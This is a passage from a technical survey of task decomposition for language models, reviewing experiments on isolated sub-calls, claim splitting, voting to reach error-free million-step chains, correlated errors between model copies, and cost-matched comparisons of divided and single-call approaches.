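Hiding the draft raised precision by about six or seven points on both kinds of list. Separating the questions from each other then lowered it by four points on one kind and raised it by one point on the other. These last differences could easily be noise, since the tests had only 56 and 55 questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues attribute the benefit to models' tendency to repeat errors in their context, which would also explain why hiding the draft mattered more than hiding the other questions.

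Even when a tree keeps its workers apart, a badly worded sub-question can bias a worker by repeating a claim from the draft. On the category lists, the factored version scored 0.22 with open questions but 0.19 with yes/no questions, which contain the claim under test. In informal trials, ChatGPT tended to agree with such claims whether or not they were true.

Dhuliawala and colleagues scored biographies automatically for factual accuracy. The score rose from 60.8 in the joint version to 63.7 in the factored one, and to 71.4 when they added calls that compared each answer with the draft and pointed out contradictions. These calls raised the score more than isolation had, and they had to see both texts to make the comparison.

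### What isolation costs in accuracy

So far, isolation has mostly helped or made little difference. In question answering it had a clear cost. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, asked an Anthropic model 1,200 multiple-choice questions in three ways:

- With chain of thought, it reasoned step by step in one context.
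- With chain-of-thought decomposition, it wrote sub-questions and answered them, still in one context.
- With factored decomposition, it wrote sub-questions and answered each in a separate context that did not include the original question. A final call received the original question and all the sub-answers.

The middle condition is valuable because it separates the effect of writing sub-questions from the effect of isolating them.

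The study was mainly about faithfulness, meaning whether the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues measured this indirectly. They cut the reasoning short to see how soon the model settled on its final answer. They also inserted a mistake into one step, had the model continue from there, and counted how often the answer changed. Finally, they added misleading cues to the prompt, such as a user's remark favouring a wrong answer, and measured the loss of accuracy.

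| Measure | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one context | Sub-questions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to shortened reasoning | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after a mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost to a suggested wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Writing sub-questions barely reduced accuracy, but isolating them reduced it by 3.8 percentage points, with drops on all four sets of questions. A model that had examples but gave no reasoning scored 79.7%, so isolation removed nearly two thirds of the sub-questions' gain over that model.

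One reason is that the model sometimes wrote a sub-question that made no sense without the original question, got no useful reply, and asked it again without fixing it. Radhakrishnan and colleagues had already added examples to the prompt to correct such failures. They did not train the model to divide questions, but thought doing so might reduce the loss.

The questions also fit easily into one context, so the tree had no advantage to offset the missing information. On a task too large for one worker, a tree might be worth using despite a four-point loss.

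Isolating the calls reduced the harm from the suggested answer because the calls that answered sub-questions never saw it. The calls that chose the sub-questions and gave the final answer still saw it, which may be why some of the effect remained.

The inserted mistakes also matter for the capability claim. If the top worker can answer the question alone and ignores the replies from below, a correct result is little evidence that the tree helped. With separate contexts, a mistake changed the final answer only about a third of the time. Some of the mistakes may have been irrelevant, or the model may have detected them, but in other cases it may not have needed the sub-answers. An experimenter could run the same test on a larger tree to measure how much the work at the bottom affects the result.

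### When splitting a claim helps

By 2024, researchers had reported both gains and losses from splitting claims before checking them. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, looked for an explanation by testing combinations of splitting methods, checker models and texts. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on supported texts with the accuracy on unsupported texts, so random guessing scores 50%.

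One method split single claims from Wikipedia into an average of 3.9 parts. This raised the balanced accuracy of AlignScore, a weak checker, from 54.8% to 56.9%, but lowered that of MiniCheck, a much stronger one, from 80.0% to 71.1%. *MiniCheck* (2024), the paper that introduced the stronger checker, had found that splitting claims into two to four parts made almost no difference for GPT-4, at two to four times the cost.

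Hu and colleagues describe the trade-off with a simple formula. Let A(k<sub>o</sub>) be a checker's accuracy on the original text and A(k<sub>d</sub>) its accuracy on the simpler parts. Let e<sub>r</sub> be the chance of an error from one search for evidence, and E the combined error from splitting the text and searching separately for every part. The change in accuracy is then

Δ = A(k<sub>d</sub>)(1 − E) − A(k<sub>o</sub>)(1 − e<sub>r</sub>)

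Suppose that e<sub>r</sub> is 5% and E is 12%. Splitting takes a weak checker that scores 60% on whole texts and 75% on parts from 57% to 66%. It takes a strong checker that scores 88% and 92% from about 84% to 81%, although that checker is also better at judging parts. With these error rates, splitting helps only if the checker is at least 8% more accurate on the parts, in relative terms. The numbers are invented because Hu and colleagues did not measure E or e<sub>r</sub>, but the formula explains how the same split can help one checker and harm another.

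They then tested 3,000 passages made of one to nine claims. For passages with one claim, the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cases found, fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 when the passage was split into nine parts. For passages with nine claims, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six parts, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. Two other papers report similar patterns. *CREDENCE* (2026) reports a gain of 0.2 points on a set of already simple claims and 25.8 points on complex scientific ones. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) finds that a rigid template of who, what, when, where, why and how lowers accuracy on short claims, while the accuracy of a method that adapts to the claim stays much closer to that of checking the claim whole.

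Many of the losses come from poor splitting. Hu and colleagues looked at cases where a checker was right about the whole text but wrong after the split. Some splits dropped a causal link or a contrast between two facts, some changed the meaning, and some produced ambiguous parts. For example, splitting a passage about the Russian Su-57 fighter produced the claim "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which a checker cannot judge without knowing what the factor affects or which aircraft it concerns. Asking GPT-4o to find and repair such errors raised one method's balanced accuracy on longer answers from 57.9% to 67.0%. The same checker had scored 65.3% without any splitting, so most of the gain was accuracy that splitting had lost.

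Each part also needs the right evidence. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, studied 399 complex rumours from Twitter and had people label every sub-claim and mark the sentences that bore on it. An open model's F1 score rose from 0.56 to 0.63 when it was given the labels and the marked sentences. When it was given the labels but the same full evidence for every sub-claim, its score reached only 0.59, a difference that could be due to chance. On another dataset, adding sub-claims without labels or matching evidence lowered the score from 0.76 to 0.69.

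These results are more about splitting claims than about keeping calls apart, because one prompt contained all the sub-claims and their evidence. The human labels also revealed much of the answer. When Akhter and colleagues removed the labels but kept the matched sentences, the score fell to 0.55, slightly below the undivided version. Well-chosen evidence was therefore not enough without reliable judgements about the sub-claims.

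The rule for combining verdicts can reduce performance further. *DecMetrics* (2025) attributes a slight drop to requiring every part to pass, since some parts are inessential and hard to verify. A checker's confidence is a poor guide to how finely to split a claim. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025), a system learned to split claims in ways that made a small model more confident, but on one dataset accuracy barely changed.

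### Splitting compared with checking again

A tree gets more attempts than a single call, and this alone can help it find errors. Zhang, Roy and Yang (2026), in *Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation*, controlled for the number of attempts and also included human participants. Their system, DecoVal, checks database queries written by a language model. It rewrites a query as smaller blocks that together do the same thing, and gives each block its own requirement, such as computing the average quantity ordered for a given part.

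Students who knew SQL, the language of the queries, rejected 4 of 11 incorrect queries when they saw them whole and 10 of 11 when they saw them in blocks. They accepted all six correct queries either way. If the methods were equally good, the probability of a gap that large would be about 0.02 by Fisher's exact test. A block took just under four minutes, so this is unusually direct evidence that people can do short checks well. However, each student judged all the blocks of a query and could remember the earlier ones. Students also spent about 16 minutes on an incorrect query in blocks, compared with eight on a whole one, partly because they had to finish the remaining blocks after finding an error.

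The test on models used 305 queries, of which 243 were incorrect. DecoVal made about four judgements per query and rejected the query if any block failed. In the control, the model judged the whole query the same number of times and rejected it if any attempt did. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave these results:

| Method | Incorrect queries rejected | Correct queries rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Whole query, once | 61 of 243 | 6 of 62 |
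| Whole query, repeated | 83 of 243 | 6 of 62 |
| Blocks | 97 of 243 | 8 of 62 |

Blocks caught 36 more errors than a single check. Repetition alone accounted for 22 of these, and splitting added the other 14, along with two more false rejections. Without the control for repetition, all 36 would have seemed to come from splitting, more than twice its actual effect.

These results also complicate the idea that isolation matters less as workers improve. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and splitting helped all three models catch more errors. But for GPT-5.5 and Astra, false rejections rose enough to cancel most of the benefit, and balanced accuracy varied by less than three points across all block sizes. GPT-5.6 Sol, neither the oldest nor the newest of the three, benefited most, gaining 5.8 points at its best block size. Splitting also caught more additional errors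 in complicated queries than in simple ones, so a stronger worker may need a harder task to benefit from splitting.

Some errors were visible only in the whole query. In one case, each block looked right on its own, but one step kept rows that had no match in another table, and a later step turned each of them into an extra row in the result. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 13 errors when checking whole queries that it missed when checking blocks, and using both methods raised the total caught to 110.

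In principle, if the requirements fit together and every block meets its own requirement, the whole query must be correct. But the requirements are written in ordinary English, and one can sound right without specifying what should happen to an unmatched row.

### How far one level of division can go

Most of these systems are trees one level deep. A deeper tree repeats the same division and recombination, so the experiments can reveal problems that HCH would have at every level.

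When a part is too hard for a worker, HCH lets the worker divide it again. That won't help if the sub-question omitted something essential, because the workers below know even less. The worker could ask for clarification, as some of Ought's designs allow, but most of the systems here have no way to do this. Ambiguous claims and unanswerable sub-questions are therefore more worrying for HCH than low accuracy on hard parts.

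Success at one level is weaker evidence, because these tasks need little skill in decomposition. A summary is already divided into sentences, and George and Stuhlmüller used those sentences as the claims in their test on scientific papers. Their program multiplied the verdicts together, while a worker in HCH would have to weigh conflicting answers and decide what to ask next. No checking call could delegate part of its work, so the experiments did not test whether workers know when to stop dividing a task.

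One level of delegation also covers little text when each worker is as limited as a person with ten minutes. The worker in the earlier example had room for ten sub-answers. If each of the ten workers below it reads 1,000 tokens of new text, or about 750 words, the tree covers 7,500 words, which one person could read in about half an hour. A second level would extend this to 75,000 words, about the length of a novel, but the top worker would still see only ten answers of 100 tokens each.

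## How errors accumulate over long chains of small calls

Splitting months of thought into ten-minute pieces produces a great many of them, and a mistake in one can spoil everything built on it, as happened in the Relay Game with a bug that 41 players failed to fix. If a task has s steps that must all be right, and each independently succeeds with probability p, the whole chain succeeds with probability p<sup>s</sup>.

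| Success rate per step | 100 steps | 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | about 10<sup>−4577</sup> |
| 99.8% | 82% | about 10<sup>−912</sup> |
| 99.99% | 99% | about 10<sup>−46</sup> |
| 99.9999% | 99.99% | 35% |

A worker who gets each step right 99% of the time makes a first mistake after 100 steps on average. To have a 99% chance of completing a million steps without a mistake, a worker must make only about one mistake per 100 million steps.

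The same arithmetic applies to trees. The small version of HCH in Ought's Primer uses 187 calls at depth 3. If each call is 99% reliable and the final answer depends on all of them, it will be right 15% of the time. Real trees may be right more often, since some sub-answers hardly matter. If only a third of the mistakes changed the final answer, as was the case for the mistakes Radhakrishnan and colleagues inserted, the tree would be right 54% of the time.

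### Voting until one answer leads by k

Since no language model is right 99,999,999 times in 100 million, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, repeat every step until the answers agree. Their system, MAKER, works as follows:

1. Each instance does a single step and sees only what that step requires.
2. A program discards any answer that is malformed or too long, and asks again.
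3. Fresh instances answer the same step until one answer has k more votes than any other. Only then does the chain move on.

The rule in step 3 requires an answer to lead the runner-up by k votes, which is stricter than requiring k votes in total. With k = 3, three identical answers in a row settle the step, but after one wrong vote the right answer needs four votes.

To find how often the right answer wins, suppose that each vote is right with probability p and that all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If it contains n wrong votes, it contains n + k right ones, so its probability is p<sup>n+k</sup>(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Now swap every vote. The wrong answer wins instead, with probability p<sup>n</sup>(1 − p)<sup>n+k</sup>. The first probability is (p/(1 − p))<sup>k</sup> times the second, whatever n is, so these are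 also the overall odds that the right answer wins. Its chance of winning is therefore

P = p<sup>k</sup> / (p<sup>k</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)<sup>k</sup>)

which agrees with the formula that Meyerson and colleagues take from the theory of gambling. It is a worst case, because wrong votes split among several answers are easier to beat. With p = 0.998, it gives the following:

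| Lead required (k) | Average votes per step | Steps decided wrongly | Chance of completing 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 | 1 in 500 | about 10<sup>−912</sup> |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1 in 249,000 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 3.0 | 1 in 124 million | 99.2% |
| 4 | 4.0 | 1 in 62 billion | 99.998% |

With three times as many calls, a chain that would almost certainly fail will almost certainly succeed. Longer chains need few extra votes, because the required k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For example, k = 4 is enough for a 95% chance of completing a billion steps.

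Less accurate workers need many more votes per step. For a 95% chance of completing the million steps, workers who are right 90% of the time need a winning lead of k = 8 votes, which takes about ten votes per step. Workers who are right 60% of the time need k = 42, which takes about 210 votes per step.

### A million moves without a mistake

The test was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution has 2<sup>D</sup> − 1 moves, which is 63 for six disks and 1,048,575 for 20. Earlier research had found that single calls to reasoning models were reliable up to five or six disks and then failed almost completely.

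Each instance in MAKER received the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move with another disk. The instance replied with its move and the resulting position, and the program passed both to the next instance. Answers were limited to 750 tokens, which is less than four minutes of verbal thought at the rate assumed earlier for people, so each step was well within the limits of a ten-minute worker.

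Meyerson and colleagues first measured how often various models got a random step right. Small models without special training in reasoning did about as well as more advanced ones, and error rates stayed nearly constant as the number of disks grew. They chose GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and calculated that it needed k = 3 for a 95% chance of success. By their formula, its measured error rate was therefore between about 1 in 4,500 and 1 in 270. In the full run, the error rate was on the order of one in a thousand for shorter answers but rose to about one in ten for answers over 700 tokens.

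The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Each move needed at least three votes, so the run took at least 3.1 million valid answers. The researchers estimated that GPT-4.1-mini was by far the cheapest of the commercial models and saved thousands of dollars. They also calculated that the most expensive reasoning models would have cost more than GPT-4.1-mini with voting, even if they never made a mistake and were called only once per step. An open model, gpt-oss-20B, had a lower projected cost, but the service that ran it was less reliable.

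Their cost analysis also indicates how small the pieces need to be. If each instance does m steps in a row, votes agree only when the whole sequence matches, and for a given k the expected cost rises by a factor of 1/p<sup>m−1</sup>. At p = 0.998, this factor is 1.2 for 100 steps, 7 for 1,000 and about 500 million for 10,000. The increase is therefore small until an instance does several hundred steps, which is roughly when one mistake is expected. The formula supports short pieces of work but doesn't show that single steps are best. It also assumes that p stays the same as an instance's context fills up, and this assumption favours longer pieces.

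### The strategy came from outside

Meyerson and colleagues gave the million instances a strategy for solving the puzzle, to separate what they call execution from insight. Models often suggest this strategy themselves when asked, and a short program could have followed it without any language model. The experiment therefore shows that small calls can carry out a known procedure very reliably, but it did not test whether they can find one.

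The researchers tried a more general version on multiplication. Instances propose ways to split a problem into two simpler ones and combine the results, and other instances vote for one proposal. The system splits each part in the same way, up to a maximum depth. Instances also vote on the answers to the smallest parts and on each combined result. Each vote has 2k − 1 candidates, and the first to receive k votes wins, so this version decides by total votes instead of by lead.

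With GPT-4.1-mini in every role and a depth of five, accuracy rose with k, reaching 100% on products of two five-digit numbers and 95% on products of two six-digit numbers. This is closer to HCH because the model wrote the decompositions. But multiplication is about the easiest case for a model to decompose, since its training data must have explained long multiplication many times. The method also uses a lot of compute, since with k = 3 a full five-level tree would take at least 752 calls for one product. Whether a single call could do better with the same resources is a separate question.

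Voting on proposals is also less straightforward than voting on moves. The right move at a given step in the Towers of Hanoi is always the same, so a program can count identical answers. Two good ways to approach a scientific question may have nothing in common, so voters have to judge between them. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that steps requiring insight may involve uncertainty that voting cannot remove. They also leave open whether some important problems have no suitable decomposition, or none that anyone could find with feasible computation.

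### When copies make the same mistake

The formula for voting assumes that each new vote is an independent attempt, but an average error rate doesn't show whether this is true. An error rate of one in 500 could mean that every step goes wrong once in 500 attempts, or that one step in 500 goes wrong every time. Voting corrects almost all errors in the first case. In the second, a chain of a million steps contains about 2,000 steps that no number of votes will fix.

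Most real cases lie between the two. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) describes the range with a factor f that multiplies the original error rate e. If m copies always fail together, f is 1 and voting does not reduce errors. If they fail independently, f is e<sup>m−1</sup>. For three copies, each with an error rate of 1 in 500, the resulting error rates at the two extremes differ by a factor of 250,000.

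Voting makes things worse when most copies give the same wrong answer. If only 40% of them are right about a step, the formula gives the right answer a 23% chance of winning with k = 3, and less than 2% with k = 10. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves more generally that, as the number of votes in a majority vote grows, the more probable of two answers almost always wins, whether or not it is correct. One such step makes a long chain unlikely to succeed, however reliable the other steps are.

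Meyerson and colleagues looked for shared mistakes by running GPT-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 steps, and no step went wrong in both runs. This suggests that typical errors don't recur on the same steps. But at an error rate of one or two in a thousand, each run would contain only ten to twenty mistakes, too few to rule out a handful of much harder steps among a million.

The full run did contain some steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. If all steps had been equally hard, there would have been one or two at most. There were many more when the program accepted long answers and repaired malformed ones. Discarding these answers prevented some of the double errors, apparently because an instance that breaks the format has often become confused earlier in its reasoning. Rejection had little effect on the average error rate and helped mainly by making the remaining errors less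 correlated.

Step 10,241 took 18 votes, far more than any other. The program lists the disks on a peg from bottom to top, but some instances read one of the lists in reverse. They thought disk 14 was on top when it was at the bottom, so they put disk 13 on that peg, where the top disk was disk 2. Two groups of instances made this illegal move but recorded the resulting position differently, so the program counted them as separate answers. If it had compared only the moves, it would have combined their votes and the vote would have been closer.

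An ordinary program could have rejected both wrong answers immediately by checking that no disk was on top of a smaller one. Such a check works even if every copy makes the same mistake. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes the logically sound local checks in its theory from the votes in MAKER, which are repeated random samples, and describes the similarity between the two as only structural. Logically sound checks are hard to write for the questions HCH is supposed to answer.

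### How alike the mistakes are

Copies of one model often make the same mistakes on harder tasks. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran two sizes of Qwen3 on each of 1,171 problems, eight times with written reasoning and eight times without, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem were identical.

| Test | Possible answers | Identical errors without reasoning | Identical errors with reasoning |
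|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Open | 30–38% | 49–51% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | Open | 10–14% | 19–26% |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | Open | 16–22% | 25–59% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 4 | 61–65% | 74–77% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 10 | 59–60% | 75–77% |

(Each range gives the results for the two sizes of model.)

If copies chose at random among the wrong options, their errors would match 33% of the time with four options and 11% with ten. On the mathematics tests, where any number could be an answer, random errors would almost never match. Errors matched more often with reasoning in all ten comparisons, and in all nine when Althoubi looked only at problems that the model got wrong both with and without reasoning.

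Reasoning also made errors rarer, reducing the average share of problems on which fewer than half the copies were right from 37% to 14%. These two effects roughly cancelled out, and on MATH-500 voting captured about a quarter of the possible improvement for models both with and without reasoning. A looser step limit would therefore leave fewer steps to correct, but make each remaining one harder to correct by voting.

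The gains from voting vary widely between tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, early research found that voting raised scores by 17.9 points, which *Beyond Exponential Decay* attributes to errors that differ from one attempt to the next. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a vote among three identical calls about legal documents changed accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 points, though on only 30 test items. For questions about what a video implies without showing it, *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that a vote among three runs of Google's Gemini scored 77.4%, while a single call scored 78.5%. Two or more of the runs often misread a scene in the same way.

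More votes cannot help if no copy ever finds the right answer. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) examined 16 responses to each of 150 questions from three models. The majority was right 78.4% of the time. In 57% of the cases where it was wrong, none of the 16 responses was right, so even a perfect judge choosing among them would have failed.

On many of METR's tasks, GPT-5 either succeeded on every attempt or failed on every attempt, which is consistent with this account. If a tree's workers show the same pattern on ten-minute tasks, their failures will be concentrated on particular sub-questions, and putting those sub-questions to more copies will produce more wrong answers.

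### Different models and different wordings

Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt or using different models to make errors less alike. In the tests on legal documents, a vote among three calls worded to ask for different outputs gained only 0.19 to 1.11 points on the same 30 items. Voting had no established benefit on a further sample of 93.

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a set of questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On another set, covering 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies. Replacing weak workers with strong ones may therefore reduce the variety that voting needs.

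*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher figure, 87%. A vote among its 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Shared mistakes explain only part of that gap, because weaker models can outvote the best one even when their errors are unrelated.

Forecasts show the same tendency, but the size of the effect is less certain. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of people. Some correlation is unavoidable because each forecast is compared with the same outcome. If an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster's error is large and in the same direction.

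The copies of Hugh in HCH also share mistakes. If Hugh misunderstands a question because of something he was taught at school, all his copies will misunderstand it in the same way. Using different people would make the group more varied, but Hugh would no longer be consulting himself.

### Chain of Computation

A second system with a small context at every step solved the same 20-disk puzzle without voting. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026) describe this system, Chain of Computation, in *Planning with Transformers*. A program keeps a list of instructions outside the model. At each step, the model reads only one instruction from the list and writes new instructions, a move in the puzzle, or both, along with a number that identifies the instruction the program should load next.

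For the Towers of Hanoi, the instructions form a tree much like the one in HCH. An instruction to move three disks from peg 1 to peg 3 becomes three new ones:

1. Move the top two disks from peg 1 to peg 2.
2. Move disk 3 from peg 1 to peg 3.
3. Move the two disks from peg 2 to peg 3.

The first and third then split in the same way, until each instruction moves one disk. The worker doesn't need to know where the other disks are.

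Futuhi and Sturtevant trained small networks from scratch on examples of such steps. The one for the Towers of Hanoi had 10.8 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a current language model.

| Task | Size | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Rearranging a stack of blocks | 5–40 blocks | 100% |
| Rearranging several stacks of blocks | 5–40 blocks | 99.89% |
| Sorting pancakes by flipping the top of the stack | 5–40 pancakes | 100% |
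| Towers of Hanoi, numbered instructions | 1–15 disks | 92% |
| Towers of Hanoi, instructions in a stack | 1–20 disks | 100% |
| Searching a maze | Up to 31 × 31 cells | 449 of 450 searches |

The 92% figure comes from training that left out 5% of the possible steps. It fell to 41% when training left out half. Most failures were arithmetic errors in calculating the number of the next instruction. In the stack version, the program always loads the instruction on top of the stack, so the network has nothing to calculate.

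The perfect score on 20 disks is less surprising than p<sup>s</sup> suggests. A solution takes 1,572,862 calls in the stack version, but each instruction specifies only a number of disks or a single disk, a starting peg and a destination, so with 20 disks there are at most 240 different instructions. The network always gives the same reply to the same instruction, so once it answers each one correctly, it will keep doing so however many times the instruction is repeated. Perfectly correlated answers are an advantage here, as they were for Ought's stored responses. But in MAKER, each instance is given the positions of all 20 disks, which are different at every step.

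The training examples supplied the decomposition, as the prompt did in MAKER, and the networks learned nothing more general. The procedure failed when a block had a number that had not appeared in training, and the maze network could not search open maps.

### Small context against full context

Futuhi and Sturtevant also give a mathematical argument that leaving out irrelevant text prevents errors. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, divides its attention among all the tokens it reads. Suppose that r tokens are relevant, that each step adds ρ irrelevant ones, and that a relevant token gets e<sup>Δ</sup> times as much attention as an irrelevant one. After t steps, the relevant tokens together receive the share

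re<sup>Δ</sup> / (re<sup>Δ</sup> + ρt)

If r is 50, ρ is 20 and e<sup>Δ</sup> is 100, the share falls to a half after 250 steps and to 2.4% after 10,000. In the paper's model, the error rate per step rises until the network does no better than random guessing. With a small context, the share no longer depends on t, so the error rate stays constant. However, the proof assumes a network with one layer of attention and a constant e<sup>Δ</sup>, whereas large models have many layers and may learn to ignore irrelevant text more effectively.

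Their experimental comparison with full context is uninformative. They gave the maze task to Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose model about 778 times as large as their own network, with either the current maze alone or everything accumulated so far. The model failed every search in both conditions, usually at the first step, before much irrelevant text could build up. A better test would be to train two copies of the small network on the same examples, one with the current instruction and one with the full history, and compare their error rates as the history grows.

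## Divided work compared with one long call at equal cost

Dividing a task usually adds computation, so if seven calls do better than one, the reason may be the division or just the extra computation. In *HERMES*, Li, Goswami and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations by giving a single call as much computation as all the separate calls combined.

In Hermes, a coordinating instance has three steps and a context of about 8,000 tokens. In each of the first two steps, it can send tasks to up to three fresh instances of the same model, which see only the text of their task and return a short report. The coordinator must answer in the last step. A run can therefore fill seven contexts, or about 56,000 tokens.

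The coordinator can use the other instances in six ways. Three are forms of search, in which the instances attempt the whole problem independently, attempt it by different named methods, or solve separate parts of it. The others are checks on the current answer, on the steps behind it, or on a disagreement between candidate answers. The three levels of Hermes differ in how much of this the model decides:

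| Level | What the software fixes | What the model chooses |
|---|---|---|
| L3 | One strategy | The wording of the tasks |
| L2 | Whether a step is for searching or checking | A strategy of that kind, and the wording |
| L1 | Only the list of six strategies | The strategy and the wording at every step |

Li and colleagues compared Hermes at levels L2 and L1 with a single 8,000-token call on 238 problems from the mathematics competitions AIME and HMMT. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, got 37.1% right in a single call, but delegating lowered this to 15.1% at L2 and 16.2% at L1. Two stronger models, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, did at least as well with Hermes as in a single call. On 88 problems that the researchers built to suit particular strategies, Sonnet 5 did slightly better at L2 than at L1. The comparison did not include L3, where Hermes resembles earlier systems with one fixed strategy.

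The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B to delegate, first on successful runs by the two stronger models and then by reinforcement learning that moved gradually from L2 towards L1. These are its scores at L1:

| Problems | One call, 8,000 tokens | One call, 56,000 tokens | Hermes before training | Hermes after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME and HMMT | 37.1% | 41.8% | 16.2% | 47.3% |
| Built to suit the strategies | 50.7% | 59.7% | 26.8% | 74.0% |
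| BeyondAIME | 24.8% | 31.1% | 12.2% | 38.5% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 36.2% | 40.3% | 18.2% | 44.0% |
| FrontierScience | 23.6% | 24.6% | 8.8% | 24.1% |

After training, Hermes beat the 56,000-token call on all four sets of mathematics problems, but not on the science questions. General improvement at mathematics does not explain the higher mathematics scores, because the trained model's score in a single short call hardly changed. However, the comparison equalizes only the maximum number of tokens. A single call can stop as soon as it has an answer, so it may have used far fewer than 56,000.

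The gain over the long call was largest on the specially built problems, at 14 points, compared with about five on the competition problems. Nearly a third of the built problems ask for the sum of the answers to two or three unrelated questions, so they are easy to divide into separate tasks. On the competition problems, the model split the task much less often after training than before. Most of the other strategies give each instance the whole problem, which makes them closer to repeated attempts than to HCH.

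Repeated attempts alone did nearly as well as the trained model with Hermes. Recursive Self-Aggregation, in which a model combines several of its own candidate solutions, scored 46.0% on the competition problems with the untrained Qwen3-4B. That is within two points of the trained model, although the two methods may have used different amounts of computation. Hermes reached 55.6% when subagents could delegate to subagents of their own, but such a run can fill 43 contexts, or 344,000 tokens, so the 56,000-token call is no longer a fair control.

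### Ways to make the cost equal

An experimenter can give the undivided version the same resources in several ways, each with its own weakness:

| Comparison | What the undivided version gets | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Equal tokens | The same number of tokens in total | Reading a token usually costs less than writing one |
| Equal money | The same bill | The result depends on prices and on which models do the work |
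| Repeated sampling | As many attempts at the whole task as the budget allows | The whole task has to fit in one attempt |
| One long call | A context big enough for everything | The model may stop early or handle long text badly |

Repeated sampling can be a strong baseline when a program can check the answers. Suppose one attempt at the whole task succeeds 30% of the time, and a divided run costs six times as much and succeeds 70% of the time. The divided run more than doubles the success rate of a single attempt, but six independent attempts cost the same and include at least one success 88% of the time, since 1 − 0.7<sup>6</sup> = 0.88. Without a way to check answers, the attempts have to be combined by voting, which does not help if they share the same mistake.

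"Equal tokens" can mean several things. A group of agents often reads the same instructions many times, so a limit on all tokens penalises it heavily, while a limit on written tokens ignores the repeated reading. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) reports a pilot in which a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. If a written token costs five times as much as one it reads, reading still makes up 92% of the bill. EleutherAI's padded prompts were an early attempt to equalise computation, but they gave the model extra tokens that it could not use for written reasoning.

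### Recursive calls on long inputs

Zhang and colleagues reported the average cost per question for Recursive Language Models, in which a model writes code to search a long text and calls models on parts of it. They also tested a version that could write code but not make sub-calls, which is a useful control because keeping the text outside the model's context may help even without delegation. GPT-5 was the coordinator in these tests, and the cheaper GPT-5-mini answered the sub-calls.

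| Task | GPT-5 in one call | Code, no sub-calls | Code and one level of sub-calls | Up to three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a code repository | 24.0 ($0.13) | 58.0 ($0.18) | 62.0 ($0.11) | 58.0 ($0.15) |
| Questions about 1,000 documents | 0 | 88.0 ($0.44) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 92.0 ($0.51) |
| OOLONG | 44.0 ($0.14) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.51) |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 ($0.16) | 43.9 ($0.69) | 58.0 ($0.33) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

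On the code repository and the documents, nearly all the improvement came without any sub-calls. The documents ran to between 6 and 11 million tokens, far more than fits in GPT-5's context, so the single call could not attempt those questions. A model that can search the text for a name and read the passages around it can do well without a second model.

Delegation mattered more on OOLONG, where the model has to classify almost every line of a long text by its meaning and then combine the results. A keyword search can't classify the lines reliably, but a program can send them to sub-calls and count the answers. One level of sub-calls cost about three times as much as the single call, so the better comparison is with the code-only version, which scored 20 points lower at a similar cost.

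In OOLONG-Pairs, the model must find all pairs of entries that meet some condition. On this task, adding sub-calls to the code-only version raised the score by 14 points and halved the average cost, so extra spending cannot explain the gain. But costs varied a lot between runs, and the two tasks had only 50 and 20 questions.

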